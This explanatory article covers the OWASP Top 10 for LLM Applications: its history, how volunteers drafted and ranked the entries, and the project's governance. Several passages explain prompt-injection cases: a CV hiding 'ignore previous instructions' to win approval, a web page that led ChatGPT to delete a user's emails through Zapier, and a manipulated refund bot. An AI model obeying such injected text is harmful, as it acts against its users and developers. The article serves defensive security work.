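# The OWASP GenAI Security Project: how volunteers write the standard lists of AI security risks

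## What OWASP is and why it writes lists of ten

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance and tools for making software secure. Its best-known publication is the OWASP Top 10, a ranked list of the most critical security risks in web applications, programs people use through a browser, such as an online bank. In 2023 another group of OWASP volunteers began a similar list for software that relies on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. That list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM Top 10), is now part of a larger body of work on AI, the OWASP GenAI Security Project.

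By OWASP's own account, the organisation started on 1 December 2001 and became a US nonprofit corporation on 21 April 2004. Most of its output comes from its projects, of which more than 275 are active. Each project is a group of volunteers who look after one document or tool. One project maintains Juice Shop, an intentionally insecure web application on which people practise finding flaws. OWASP also has more than 250 local chapters, open to anyone interested in the subject. A global board of seven people oversees the foundation. According to the *Global Board* page, OWASP's members elect the board for two-year terms, and it generally meets in public once a month to set strategy, policy and the annual budget. OWASP had no elected board for its first ten years.

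Everything OWASP publishes is free. Much of it carries a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy, translate, adapt or sell the text as long as they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. A company can build a training course or a product around an OWASP list without asking or paying, but the foundation keeps the OWASP name and logo as registered trademarks.

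### The first list

The OWASP Top 10 began as a response to the SANS Top 20, a list of flaws in widely used network and infrastructure products. Jeff Williams, a security consultant who later chaired OWASP, recalls meetings with US government agencies in the early 2000s in *User:Jeff Williams*, a profile on OWASP's old wiki. Officials agreed that insecure applications were a problem, but they were busy with the SANS list. Williams decided that application security needed its own top ten, and a small team at his company, Aspect Security, led the drafting.

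In Infosec Institute's interview *Transform your organization with a Security Champion*, Williams described writing down a personal top ten, taking it to work, arguing about it with colleagues for a few days and then publishing it. The team had no dataset and relied on three or four years of experience reviewing applications for large companies, and on its own sense of what mattered.

The first Top 10 dates from 13 January 2003. Williams's email *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (2003) went to a security mailing list late on Sunday 12 January, with the press release for the next morning's announcement. OWASP (2013) also gave 2003 as the year of first release when it celebrated the project's tenth anniversary. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, puts the first list in 2001 in a book chapter, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.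 But Aspect Security did not exist until April 2002, so its staff cannot have drafted anything in 2001. The earlier date may come from confusing the list's release with the founding of OWASP itself.

InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities*, a news report from the day of the launch, described original entries such as "broken access control", which lets a logged-in user open other people's accounts, and "command injection", in which an attacker slips commands into information that the application passes to another system. Broken access control is first on the 2025 list, and injection is fifth. Williams told the Infosec Institute that the plan had been to get the first ten problems under control and then move on to harder ones, and he called the lack of progress a failure of OWASP. But he put most of the blame on the market. Buyers cannot see how secure a piece of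 software is, so sellers have little reason to spend money on security, and a list that tells developers what to fix does not change that.

### From an argument at work to 2.8 million applications

The web list is now based on much more evidence. For OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), twelve named companies and several anonymous donors contributed test results on more than 2.8 million applications. Each contributor reported how many applications it had tested in a given year and how many of them had at least one instance of each weakness. The weaknesses are classified using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains.

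OWASP used these figures to calculate prevalence, the share of tested applications with at least one instance of a given weakness. An application with four instances of a flaw counts the same as one with 4,000. This corrects for a difference in how flaws are recorded. Human testers tend to write up a repeated flaw once, while automated scanners log every occurrence, so a raw total would mostly reflect which testing method was used.

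Prevalence is only half of how OWASP measures risk. The other half comes from scores for ease of exploitation and technical impact, which OWASP took from about 175,000 public records of known vulnerabilities and averaged for each type of weakness. A more common weakness can therefore rank below a rarer one. Cryptographic failures appeared in 3.80% of tested applications on average and broken access control in 3.73%, but broken access control ranks first and cryptographic failures fourth.

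The team also had to decide what counts as one category. It spent several months sorting the 589 types of weakness in the data, preferring root causes ("misconfiguration") to symptoms ("denial of service") because a developer who knows the root cause knows what to repair. The team put 248 types into the ten categories, with a limit of 40 per category. OWASP admits that some overlap is practically unavoidable.

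Eight of the ten categories come from test data and two from a survey of professionals who build and secure applications, an approach OWASP calls "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven". OWASP uses the survey because test data lags behind new weaknesses. Somebody has to notice a weakness, work out how to test for it and build the test into a tool, which may take years. Some risks may never show up in automated tests at all. Failures in the software supply chain, such as a compromised component that thousands of programs reuse, had fewer occurrences in the 2025 data than any other category, but they rank third because survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for them as a top concern. Logging and alerting failures also made the list through the survey.

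The LLM Top 10 adopted the ranked categories and the practitioners' vote, but it had no comparable data to draw on. Wilson recalls that in the spring of 2023 there was very little organised research on the security of language models, let alone test results from millions of applications. The early editions therefore relied on judgement alone. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, reports that the 2026 edition was the first to count recorded incidents, giving them a weight of only a quarter.

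### An awareness document that people use as a rule

OWASP wants the Top 10 to make developers and their managers aware of common risks. Ten items are few enough to remember and to fit into a short course. From the start, people also saw the list as a way for customers to hold vendors to a minimum set of expectations. The press release by OWASP (2003) quoted Stephen Christey, an editor of MITRE's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, who thought customers could use it this way.

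OWASP at first encouraged this. In the introduction to the next edition, OWASP (2004) told organisations that the listed vulnerabilities needed fixing immediately and invited them to adopt the list as a "minimum standard". MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2004)* records that compliance with version 1.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security rules for businesses that handle card payments, required the 2004 list. A shop could therefore fail an audit over a list whose first edition consultants had drafted in a few days of argument.

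The foundation has since become much more cautious. In its advice on using the 2021 edition, OWASP calls the Top 10 primarily an awareness document, and "the bare minimum" for anyone who insists on using it as a standard for coding or testing. It is hard to use as a standard because many entries describe risks that no test can confirm or rule out. Most forms of testing cannot detect "insecure design", for example, and to judge whether a company's logging works, an assessor has to interview staff and look at how they handled real incidents. No tool can therefore cover the whole list, and OWASP calls claims of full coverage "simply untrue".

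OWASP refers anyone who needs a pass or a fail to its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a much longer set of requirements that a tester can check one by one. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from a penetration tester's perspective, similarly concludes that ordering a test "according to the Top 10" is a bad idea, observing that half the categories now span more than 30 types of weakness each. OWASP's own wording can still confuse readers, because its current project page describes the list both as "the reference standard" for web risks and as a "standard awareness document".

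None of these lists has legal force by itself, but Respan points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. The volunteers who choose the ten categories therefore have more influence than the word "awareness" suggests.

### Why language models need a list of their own

An LLM application is software that sends text or other input to a large language model and uses its output. Examples include customer-service chatbots and tools that summarise email. The model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer writes instructions in ordinary language, and the application adds the user's question, perhaps with documents or the results of a web search. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, called the prompt.

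The trouble this causes is easiest to see by comparison with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose an online shop pastes whatever a visitor types into the search box into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the command, and may be able to steal the customer records. The parameterised query reliably prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the database handles the text, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

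Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its developer's intentions, whether a user types it or somebody hides it in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate uses hidden text to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction instead of as data to score.

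Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, and David C thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, and nothing marks the recruiter's words as an order and the candidate's words as material to assess. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise instructions or by putting markers around untrusted text, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filtering for known attack phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection also acknowledges that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

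David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection mostly has been. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he states it as likely, not certain. Either way, developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and should limit what the model can do when that happens, using ordinary code that the model cannot bypass. He cites a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a tool that reads email from strangers would have no access to anything a stranger should not touch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the 2026 LLM Top 10 also advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will fail.

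Many older security practices still apply to the software around the model, such as access permissions and limits on how many requests one user can make. But the advice for the first risk on the LLM list has to differ from the older list's advice on injection, because developers know how to fix the older problem and can only contain the newer one.

The GenAI Security Project, which maintains that list, now has eight initiatives, or working groups, covering subjects such as AI agents, data security and governance. It published the third edition of the LLM Top 10 in August 2026. By late October it had also released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a guide to deliberately attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing limits on agents while they run. Volunteers write the project's guidance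 under open licences. Companies sponsor the work, and the project announced its latest four sponsors in September (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

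## Drafting the first list in 2023

Steve Wilson began looking into language model security in the spring of 2023. He had spent most of his career building large software systems and had worked in security for only two and a half years, as chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications. In the O'Reilly chapter, he describes collecting research papers and blog posts and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few examples from the web Top 10 and asked it to write a list for language models in a similar format. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that he worked on this first version, 0.1, alone over one weekend.

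Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, who had led the drafting of the first web Top 10. He wanted to know whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing, and did not tell Williams that a machine had written most of it. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, an interview from about early June 2023, Wilson recalled being "kind of embarrassed" about the draft. Williams replied that it was better than what anybody starts with for a top ten, and that Wilson should submit it to OWASP as a project.

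In that interview, Wilson did not mention ChatGPT's part in the list, and OWASP's introduction to the project's repository simply credits him with the first version. Some of the volunteers who revised the list that summer may not have known where it came from. Because Wilson kept quiet, Williams's opinion of the list did not depend on what he thought of chatbots. But Williams was judging a starting point, and he had no reason to suspect that nobody had reasoned through each item. Several entries, such as "improper error handling" and "insufficient access controls", are ordinary web flaws, roughly as one would expect from a program imitating a web list.

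### Approval and a call for volunteers

OWASP's board approved the project in May, and the project's OWASP repository dates from 16 May. A week later, OWASP (2023) announced the project publicly, inviting anyone interested to a video call on 31 May and giving newcomers a reading list of twelve articles, many on prompt injection or poisoned training data. About 170 people joined the call, and the group gave itself eight weeks to finish the list.

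Version 0.5, the halfway point, came out on 1 July. In it, OWASP (2023) dated every entry to that day and described the group as a month old. In his announcement on OWASP's website, Wilson wrote that the project had launched "just five weeks ago", which fits the public announcement of 23 May. The security company Trend Micro, writing before version 1.0 existed, also dated the first draft to May and the update to 1 July.

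Version 1.1 came out in October 2023, but its download page, OWASP's *LLM Top 10 for LLMs 2024* (2024), is dated 11 April 2024.

### What the volunteers threw out

The volunteers brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. (Infosecurity Magazine reports "over 45" proposals.) The table matches the entries in three versions of the list by subject, with each entry's rank in brackets.

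| Version 0.1, May | Version 0.5, 1 July | Version 1.0, 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections (1) | Prompt injection (1) | Prompt injection (1) |
| – | Insecure output handling (2) | Insecure output handling (2) |
| Training data poisoning (10) | Training data poisoning (3) | Training data poisoning (3) |
| – | Denial of service (4) | Model denial of service (4) |
| – | Supply chain (5) | Supply chain vulnerabilities (5) |
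| Data leakage (2) | Data leakage (7) | Sensitive information disclosure (6) |
| Insufficient access controls (8) | Permission issues (6) | Merged into insecure plugin design |
| – | Insecure plugins (10) | Insecure plugin design (7) |
| – | Excessive agency (8) | Excessive agency (8) |
| Overreliance on LLM-generated content (6) | Overreliance (9) | Overreliance (9) |
| – | – | Model theft (10) |
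| Inadequate sandboxing (3) | – | – |
| Unauthorized code execution (4) | – | – |
| Server-side request forgery (5) | – | – |
| Inadequate AI alignment (7) | – | – |
| Improper error handling (9) | – | – |

OWASP said that version 0.5 kept and improved half of the original entries and replaced the rest. Only four original entries clearly carried over under the same name. The fifth was probably "insufficient access controls", since "permission issues" in version 0.5 covers a similar risk.

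Two of the discarded entries, unauthorised code execution and server-side request forgery, described what an attacker achieves, which does not tell a developer what to fix. Server-side request forgery means tricking a server into making a request for the attacker, often to a system that outsiders cannot reach. Version 0.5 lists both as possible results of insecure output handling, a new entry.

Gavin Klondike, a security consultant who wrote that entry with a few others, explained the problem in an August 2023 interview, The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, fed a model's output straight into a Python interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. A user who got the model to write a system command could therefore run that command on the server. The volunteers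 debated the root of the problem, and Klondike attributed it to a missing trust boundary, meaning that the application should check the model's output as it would check anything a user typed.

The other three discarded entries left fewer traces. Sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can reach only what it needs, remains as one of the measures against poisoned training data. Version 1.1 mentions error messages as something an attacker might study while probing a plugin. OWASP wrote that it did not want to "simply reiterate" flaws from its other lists, which probably counted against a general entry on error handling.

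"Inadequate AI alignment" meant that a model's objectives and behaviour did not match its intended use. Dropping it makes sense for a list aimed at developers, because someone who rents a model from OpenAI can do little about its alignment but can decide what it has permission to do. The new entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions by a model, whatever made it go wrong. In one scenario in version 0.5, a company instructs its customer-service model to refund no more than one month's fees, but a customer manipulates the model into refunding 100 years' worth. OWASP recommends building the limit into the refund system, so that it holds regardless of what the model outputs.

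Events outside the group also changed the list. While the volunteers were still working, OpenAI released the official version of its plugin system, which lets ChatGPT use outside services. Wilson said that plugins were missing from the first cut and "climbed" onto the list because real exploits appeared. Klondike described one involving Zapier, a service that connects applications. A user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to delete the user's emails. ChatGPT passed the deletion instruction to Zapier, which already had access to the mailbox and would carry it out automatically. Zapier fixed this by requiring the user to confirm such actions.

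### The release candidate

In version 0.9, the release candidate, OWASP (2023) merged two entries and added one that had just missed version 0.5. A comparison of the lists shows that it merged "permission issues" into insecure plugin design and added model theft.

The volunteers renamed "data leakage" to "sensitive information disclosure" after some argument. Klondike thought the new name was better because several different mistakes lead to the same disclosure. One company had asked whether it could train a model on all its customers' information and still stop customer A from seeing customer B's. Klondike said no, because the model cannot check who is entitled to see what.

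The advice on prompt injection also changed. Version 0.5 had recommended "robust input validation and sanitization" to filter out malicious input. By version 0.9, the volunteers had removed that recommendation and added a warning that nothing inside the model could reliably prevent an attack. Wilson had hoped that somebody in the group would know the fix, since some members had worked on AI security at large companies for five years, but none of them had an easy solution.

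### The ten entries of version 1.1

OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023, ten weeks after the public announcement. Version 1.1 followed on 16 October with the same ten entries in the same order. According to OWASP's newsletter, the first round of work on it went into typos, grammar and inconsistencies. The categories, as OWASP (2023) described them in version 1.1, are:

1. Prompt injection: crafted input makes the model serve an attacker, either directly, when the attacker types it, or indirectly, when a web page or file contains it.
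2. Insecure output handling: an application passes the model's output to a browser or another program without checking it first.
3. Training data poisoning: someone tampers with the data a model learns from, to introduce a weakness, a hidden trigger or a bias.
4. Model denial of service: an attacker sends requests that consume so much computing power that the service slows down for everyone or runs up a large bill.
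5. Supply chain vulnerabilities: the application depends on a library, dataset or ready-made model from somebody else that is out of date or that an attacker has altered.
6. Sensitive information disclosure: the model reveals personal data, trade secrets or other confidential material in its answers.
7. Insecure plugin design: a plugin accepts unchecked text from the model, or acts on a request without confirming that the user has the right to make it.
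8. Excessive agency: the model can take damaging actions because its developer gave it too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.
9. Overreliance: people or systems trust the model's output without checking it, although it may be false or unsafe.
10. Model theft: someone copies a proprietary model, either by stealing its files or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

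The entries overlap, partly because they cover different stages of the same attack. Wilson said that an attack might start with prompt injection and then need two or three other vulnerabilities to do real harm. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them by sending spam from the user's account. The hidden instructions are prompt injection, but they work only because the assistant's email plugin can send messages as well as read them.

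OWASP classifies this case as excessive agency and gives three ways to prevent it that don't depend on spotting the malicious email. The developer can choose a plugin that only reads mail, connect the plugin to the mailbox with read-only permission, or require the user to approve every message before it is sent.

The volunteers took several versions to distinguish some risks from each other. They first called insecure output handling "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which left it unclear why it needed its own entry. In version 1.1 they dropped that phrase and explained how the entry differs from overreliance. Insecure output handling concerns what software does with a model's output before passing it on, while overreliance concerns trusting the output to be accurate and appropriate.

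### Publishing first, with no data

Wilson chose speed deliberately, arguing that the technology would have changed completely if the group had spent a year on its first version. The plugins support his case, since they went from a new product to an entry on the list within a couple of months.

The volunteers also could not wait for a dataset, because test data comes from tools built to look for particular flaws. Wilson said in June that it is hard to write such tools before anyone has settled which vulnerabilities matter, and he called the subject "a research problem, not a product development problem". Somebody had to name the categories before anyone could count cases. The volunteers knew of individual incidents, including the LangChain and Zapier exploits and a breach at OpenAI that involved a vulnerable software library. These proved that certain attacks were possible, but there were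 too few to show which attacks were most common.

The ranking was therefore the weakest part of the list. Wilson said it involved "a lot of spreadsheets" and a lot of voting, and that prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable weakness at the time. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came top because it affects everyone who uses a model, while insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. This is a reasonable way to order risks by how many developers face them, but it gives little idea of how much damage each one does. In August, Klondike was already predicting that supply chain problems would move up from fifth place to second or third in the next version.

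Publishing drafts also caused problems, because people treated them as finished. SoS-VO's *OWASP Lists 10 Most Critical Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* summarises a CSO Online report whose examples include poor sandboxing and unauthorised code execution, which were both in version 0.1 but gone by July. Chopskie's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* (2023), a 12 July post for the testing company Bright Security, printed the ten entries of version 0.1 but called them version 0.5. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited the real version 0.5 in an advisory that month, although Wilson had introduced it as a "preview".

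Anyone who relied on version 0.5 lost little, since all its subjects appeared in version 1.0 in some form. But the text was rough. The entry on poisoned data had a misspelled title and referred readers to "inadequate sandboxing", which was no longer on the list. Version 0.1 was less reliable, because the volunteers discarded about half of it within weeks. Publishing early still seems right, since the realistic alternative was no list in 2023. But the OWASP name drew press attention to a largely machine-written draft, which OWASP could have labelled more clearly.

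### How people received it

Sotiropoulos reported that the announcement of version 1.0 drew 30,000 views and 200 reposts within a day. Infosecurity Magazine called the list the "first industry standard" for large language models, a stronger claim than "awareness document", and noted that OWASP had led the effort rather than the companies that make the models. Security Affairs' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* reproduced the entries but described the project as "a work in progress". Chris Romeo, who co-hosts The Application Security Podcast, thought it was the fastest release of any OWASP project. He was sympathetic to the project, having worked with Williams in the 1990s.

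Critics mostly questioned whether certain entries belonged on a security list, and they began doing so before version 1.0. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, an article on the first draft, Chris Hughes of the security firm Aquia called overreliance one of the most pertinent risks but conceded that it "isn't necessarily a direct technical vulnerability". His concern, which is real but not something a security team can patch, was that developers who leave too much to a model will lose their own skills.

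Some volunteers said excessive agency was not a security problem, while others thought it was the biggest one on the list. Wilson admitted that it was not a traditional vulnerability. The case for keeping it is still strong, because removing unnecessary permissions is ordinary security work and the email example shows what happens when nobody does it.

Overreliance is harder to defend as a single category. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that such threats become relevant because models learn from human language, but this does not explain why they are security threats. He gave a better example on the podcast. Models that write code sometimes invent the names of software packages, and attackers have published malicious packages under those names. A developer who trusts the model may install one, and checking the package first would stop the attack. But OWASP's scenarios for the same entry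 also include a model that unintentionally plagiarises, which involves no attacker and would probably lead to a copyright dispute.

Michael Erlihson, a data scientist at Salt Security, objected in the ReversingLabs article that any list of language model vulnerabilities is likely to go out of date quickly because developers keep changing the models. Wilson expected to update the list every six to twelve months after the first version came out, and to draw more on real breaches, as the other OWASP lists do.

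## Organising the volunteers and reaching decisions

The volunteers needed a lasting organisation to keep the list up to date. It began with 15 people who, OWASP said, had played key roles in version 1.0 and would help govern the project. Wilson was the overall lead, and Mike Finch of HackerOne, a company that pays hackers to report flaws, led the design. The other 13 had the title "expert".

The core team that OWASP announced in 2024 for the next edition had a clearer division of labour, with specific roles for ten of its 16 members. Wilson stayed on as project lead, and Ads Dawson took over the list. Sandy Dunn led a checklist for chief information security officers, and Emmanuel Guilherme worked on methods for gathering data. Andy Smith handled feedback, Scott Clinton industry outreach, Talesh Seeparsan translations, Aubrey King public relations, John Sotiropoulos standards, and Jason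 Ross style and publishing. The other six, Leon Derczynski, Rachit Sood, Eugene Neelou, Ken Huang, Itamar Golan and Leonardo Kenji Shikida, were still called simply "experts".

Eight of the ten people with defined tasks were still on the core team in December 2026, but none of the six experts were. Having a defined task may keep a volunteer involved, or perhaps the people who took on tasks already meant to stay. Of the original 15, only Wilson, Dawson and Sotiropoulos remained.

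### Roles and votes

OWASP's *Project Governance* sets out the current rules. OWASP based them on a "meritocratic" model by Ross Gardler and Gabriel Hanganu, in which people gain influence by contributing. Some of the wording, such as the expectation that core team members "review code contributions", suits a software project better than a group that mostly writes guidance.

| Role | What the person does | How someone gets the role | Binding vote |
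|---|---|---|---|
| User | Uses the guidance and, ideally, gives feedback | By needing it | No |
| Contributor | Adds text, code or other work | No selection, required skills or expected commitment | No |
| Reviewer | Comments on other people's contributions | By reviewing for an initiative or working group | No |
| Expert | Brings specialist knowledge to a working group | Through expertise and continued significant contributions | No |
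| Initiative lead | Sets a working group's goals and coordinates its volunteers | By successfully proposing an initiative | Yes |
| Core team member | Manages the project and approves new initiatives | By leading an initiative or through appointment by the board | Yes |
| Board member | Approves budgets, settles disputes and appoints or confirms leaders | Through election by the board and core team | Yes |

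An initiative lead can also set up an expert review board to check the group's work. Its members are distinguished specialists who may not otherwise contribute, and they have no binding vote either.

OWASP calls users the project's most important members because the project would have no purpose without them. They can speak in every discussion and are encouraged to vote, but only a small group of other members has binding votes. In December 2026, OWASP's *Leadership & Contributors* listed 15 initiative leads and core team members. The five board members (Clinton, Dawson, Dunn, Sotiropoulos and Wilson) were all among the 15.

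The board and core team largely choose their own successors. Together they elect new board members and approve the initiatives whose leads then join the core team, while the board appoints people to operational roles. In the project's charter, OWASP describes the project as "decentralized" and "community-driven", which fairly describes the work, because each initiative has flexibility in deciding what to produce. But final authority is quite centralised, and ordinary volunteers can't vote anyone out.

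The foundation itself works differently, since OWASP's members elect its Global Board. The foundation also keeps some control over the project. When OWASP (2025) gave the project "flagship" status, the foundation's director, Andrew van der Stock, explained that the Global Board must vote to confirm such a promotion.

Anyone can join, so if every participant had a binding vote, a company could sign up its staff to win a ballot. Restricting votes to people who have done substantial work makes this harder, but it also protects the current leaders from volunteers who think they are doing a bad job.

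### From silence to a formal vote

The project makes most decisions without a vote, by lazy consensus. A proposal passes if nobody objects within a set period of at least 72 hours. OWASP chose 72 hours to give people with different time zones and commitments a chance to read the proposal and respond. Volunteers can suggest a change to a document on Slack, the project's chat service, or submit it directly, and the change can go ahead if nobody objects within three days.

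If somebody objects, the volunteers discuss the objection. A disagreement they can't settle goes to the initiative lead, then to the core team, and finally to the board. Questions about the project's strategic direction or legal standing always need an explicit vote.

At a meeting, a proposal normally needs a simple majority, and at least 51% of the group must be present. In a core team of 15, at least eight people must attend, and if only eight do, five can pass a proposal. An online vote without a meeting needs a majority of everyone entitled to vote. That would be eight of the 15, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

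Three of the board's five members make a quorum, and two of those three are a majority. The board can change the governance rules "unilaterally", and OWASP sets no higher threshold for doing so. Taken literally, this means two people could rewrite the rules for the whole project. Removing a board member takes a two-thirds majority of the board, or four of the five, but on the same reading two members could change that rule.

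The rules on board terms contradict each other. One passage provides for staggered two-year terms and an election by the board and core team. A later passage sets no specific term, gives one year as the desired length and has the board appoint its own members. The later passage matches the rules for the core team word for word, so somebody probably pasted it in by mistake. The rules are also inconsistent about changes to the governance model, which the core team is expected to approve but the board can make alone. These contradictions matter little while the leaders get on, but in a dispute over who is entitled to a seat, both sides could cite the rules in their favour.

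OWASP's governance rules cover how to run the project but not how to choose the entries on a list. The 2024 timetable had separate rounds of voting for choosing entries.

### One proposal, step by step

In an invented example, Ana tests software for a group of hospitals and wants the project to publish guidance on AI tools that transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. She raises the idea on Slack and finds five people willing to help.

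She then writes a one- or two-page proposal listing her goals, the planned publications, a roadmap and the people who will do the work. She would like $5,000 for test equipment. OWASP wants every initiative to have a version that costs nothing, so she also describes a shorter guide based on published research.

The core team reviews the proposal, aiming to finish within four weeks. One member asks how it differs from the existing initiative on data security, and Ana narrows the subject to attacks that alter a transcript. Another doubts that six people can write three guides in a year. The rules require enough contributors to meet the promised deadlines, so Ana cuts the plan to one guide. The final version, with committed dates, goes into the core team's Slack channel, and voting stays open for 72 hours.

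Suppose seven people vote yes, two vote no and six don't vote. The rules for initiatives require a "simple majority" of the core team and board. Ana has won if only the votes cast count, but if the general rule for online votes applies, she needs eight of the 15 and has lost by one. The rules don't specify which is right, so Ana would be wise to contact the six before the deadline.

One of them votes yes, and Ana becomes an initiative lead. This also puts her on the core team, which now has 16 people, and gives her a binding vote on other initiatives and on future board members. She reports on progress every two weeks and can settle most questions in her own group by lazy consensus. If her volunteers can't agree on whether to name a faulty product in the guide, the decision comes to her before it goes any higher.

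Two-thirds of either the core team (11 of 16) or the board (four of five) can remove Ana as lead. If she steps down and nobody replaces her, the board decides whether to retire the initiative.

### Jobs, employers and countries

The project's leaders are mostly experienced security professionals. Five of them state the length of their careers on the leadership page, from 13 to 30 years. Several of their employers sell protection against the risks the project ranks. Wilson is now chief product officer at Exabeam, a security software company. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and Dmitry Raidman is co-founder and chief technology officer of Cybeats, which works on software supply chain security. Sotiropoulos has his own company, Deep Cyber.

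Other leaders work for companies that buy such protection or build large business systems. Ron Del Rosario and Helen Oakley are at SAP, and Ross is at Salesforce. Health care is well represented, with Dunn at Knowtion Health, Rachel James at the drug maker AbbVie and Bryan Nakayama at UnitedHealth Group. Guilherme is an IT auditor at a multinational company.

The published editions credit many more people. In version 1.1, OWASP named 96 people, listing an employer for most of them, and said its contributors came from AI companies, security companies, software vendors, cloud providers, hardware makers and academia. Security firms and consultancies, such as Trustwave, Check Point and Snyk, are the largest group in these credits. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA also appear.

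The only universities listed are McMaster University in Canada, the University of Washington and the IT University of Copenhagen, and the last two share a single contributor. No government agencies are listed. Cohere, which develops language models, is listed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not. Three years later, none of the leaders listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. None listed a university as their main employer, though Dunn teaches part-time at Boise State University. James has an adjunct research role at the policy institute RAND.

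The shortage of people from model developers probably matters most for risks that arise in training, such as poisoned data, because outsiders can seldom inspect how a company trained its model. It matters less for excessive agency or insecure output handling, which depend on the application around the model. Application developers are also scarce among the leaders, though they are a main audience for the list. None of the 13 people with biographies on the leadership page describes writing applications as their main job.

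The volunteers' countries are harder to establish because the credits do not list them, but a few employers give a clue. The food delivery company iFood is Brazilian, AWARE7 is German, and several contributors came from Japan, including one from OWASP's Japanese branch. Most of the well-known employers are American. The volunteers may have become more international since then. By March 2025 OWASP had new translations in Spanish, German, Portuguese, Russian and two forms of Chinese, which must have required people who know those languages.

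### Contributors, experts and members

OWASP has published many figures for the size of the project, and they count different things.

| Date | Widest count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023, version 0.5 | Over 370 members | More than 100 experts actively contributing |
| July 2023, version 0.9 | Over 440 members | Over 125 active contributors |
| October 2023, version 1.1 | Nearly 500 experts | Over 125 active contributors |
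| November 2024 | More than 5,500 members | Over 500 experts |
| March 2025 | Nearly 8,000 active community members | Over 600 contributing experts |
| March 2026 | More than 25,000 members | None given |
| September 2026 | More than 30,000 members on LinkedIn | "Hundreds" of experts for the 2026 edition |

The meaning of "expert" changed during the first few months. In version 0.5, OWASP used the word for the hundred or so contributors and called the wider group "members". By October, it called the whole group "nearly 500 experts". The public announcement had invited anyone interested, so the figure is probably the number of people who signed up. In its report on version 1.0, Infosecurity Magazine separately listed 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and over 400 community members.

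The names in the credits are a better guide to who contributed. Version 0.5 lists 59 people, version 0.9 lists 78 and version 1.1 lists 96. The introduction to version 1.1 mentions "over 125" contributors, about 30 more than its credits list. Some volunteers may have preferred not to be named, or may have worked on proposals that the group dropped.

OWASP has given two dates for the same membership figures. In its history of the project, it wrote that "over 600 contributing experts" from more than 18 countries and over 130 companies had joined by early 2024, along with nearly 8,000 community members. In March 2025, it announced the same numbers as the project's size at that time. The later date is almost certainly right, because in November 2024 OWASP was still reporting over 500 experts, 110 companies and 5,500 members, and the project is unlikely to have shrunk on all three measures and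 then returned to the same totals.

Other organisations have repeated the number. IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond Top 10* (2025) described the project as supported by over 600 contributing experts. In 2026, IEEE's listing for the talk *Securing the LLM Stack* credited "more than 600 contributors" with building it. OWASP's own page for the LLM Top 10 gave 73 contributors in April 2025, so a reader could easily be misled by the larger number into thinking that 600 people wrote the list. The 73 appeared next to the number of stars on GitHub, the site where the volunteers keep their drafts, so it probably counts people with changes in the GitHub repository and leaves out anyone who only joined discussions or sent comments by other means.

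The membership figures are an even worse measure of how many people do the work. OWASP (2026) reported more than 25,000 members in March without explaining how it had counted them. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in a headline that its community had passed 30,000 members, and specified in the text that these were members on LinkedIn. Following a group on LinkedIn takes a few seconds and carries no duties. The figure helps estimate how many people the project's announcements can reach, but not how many people checked an entry.

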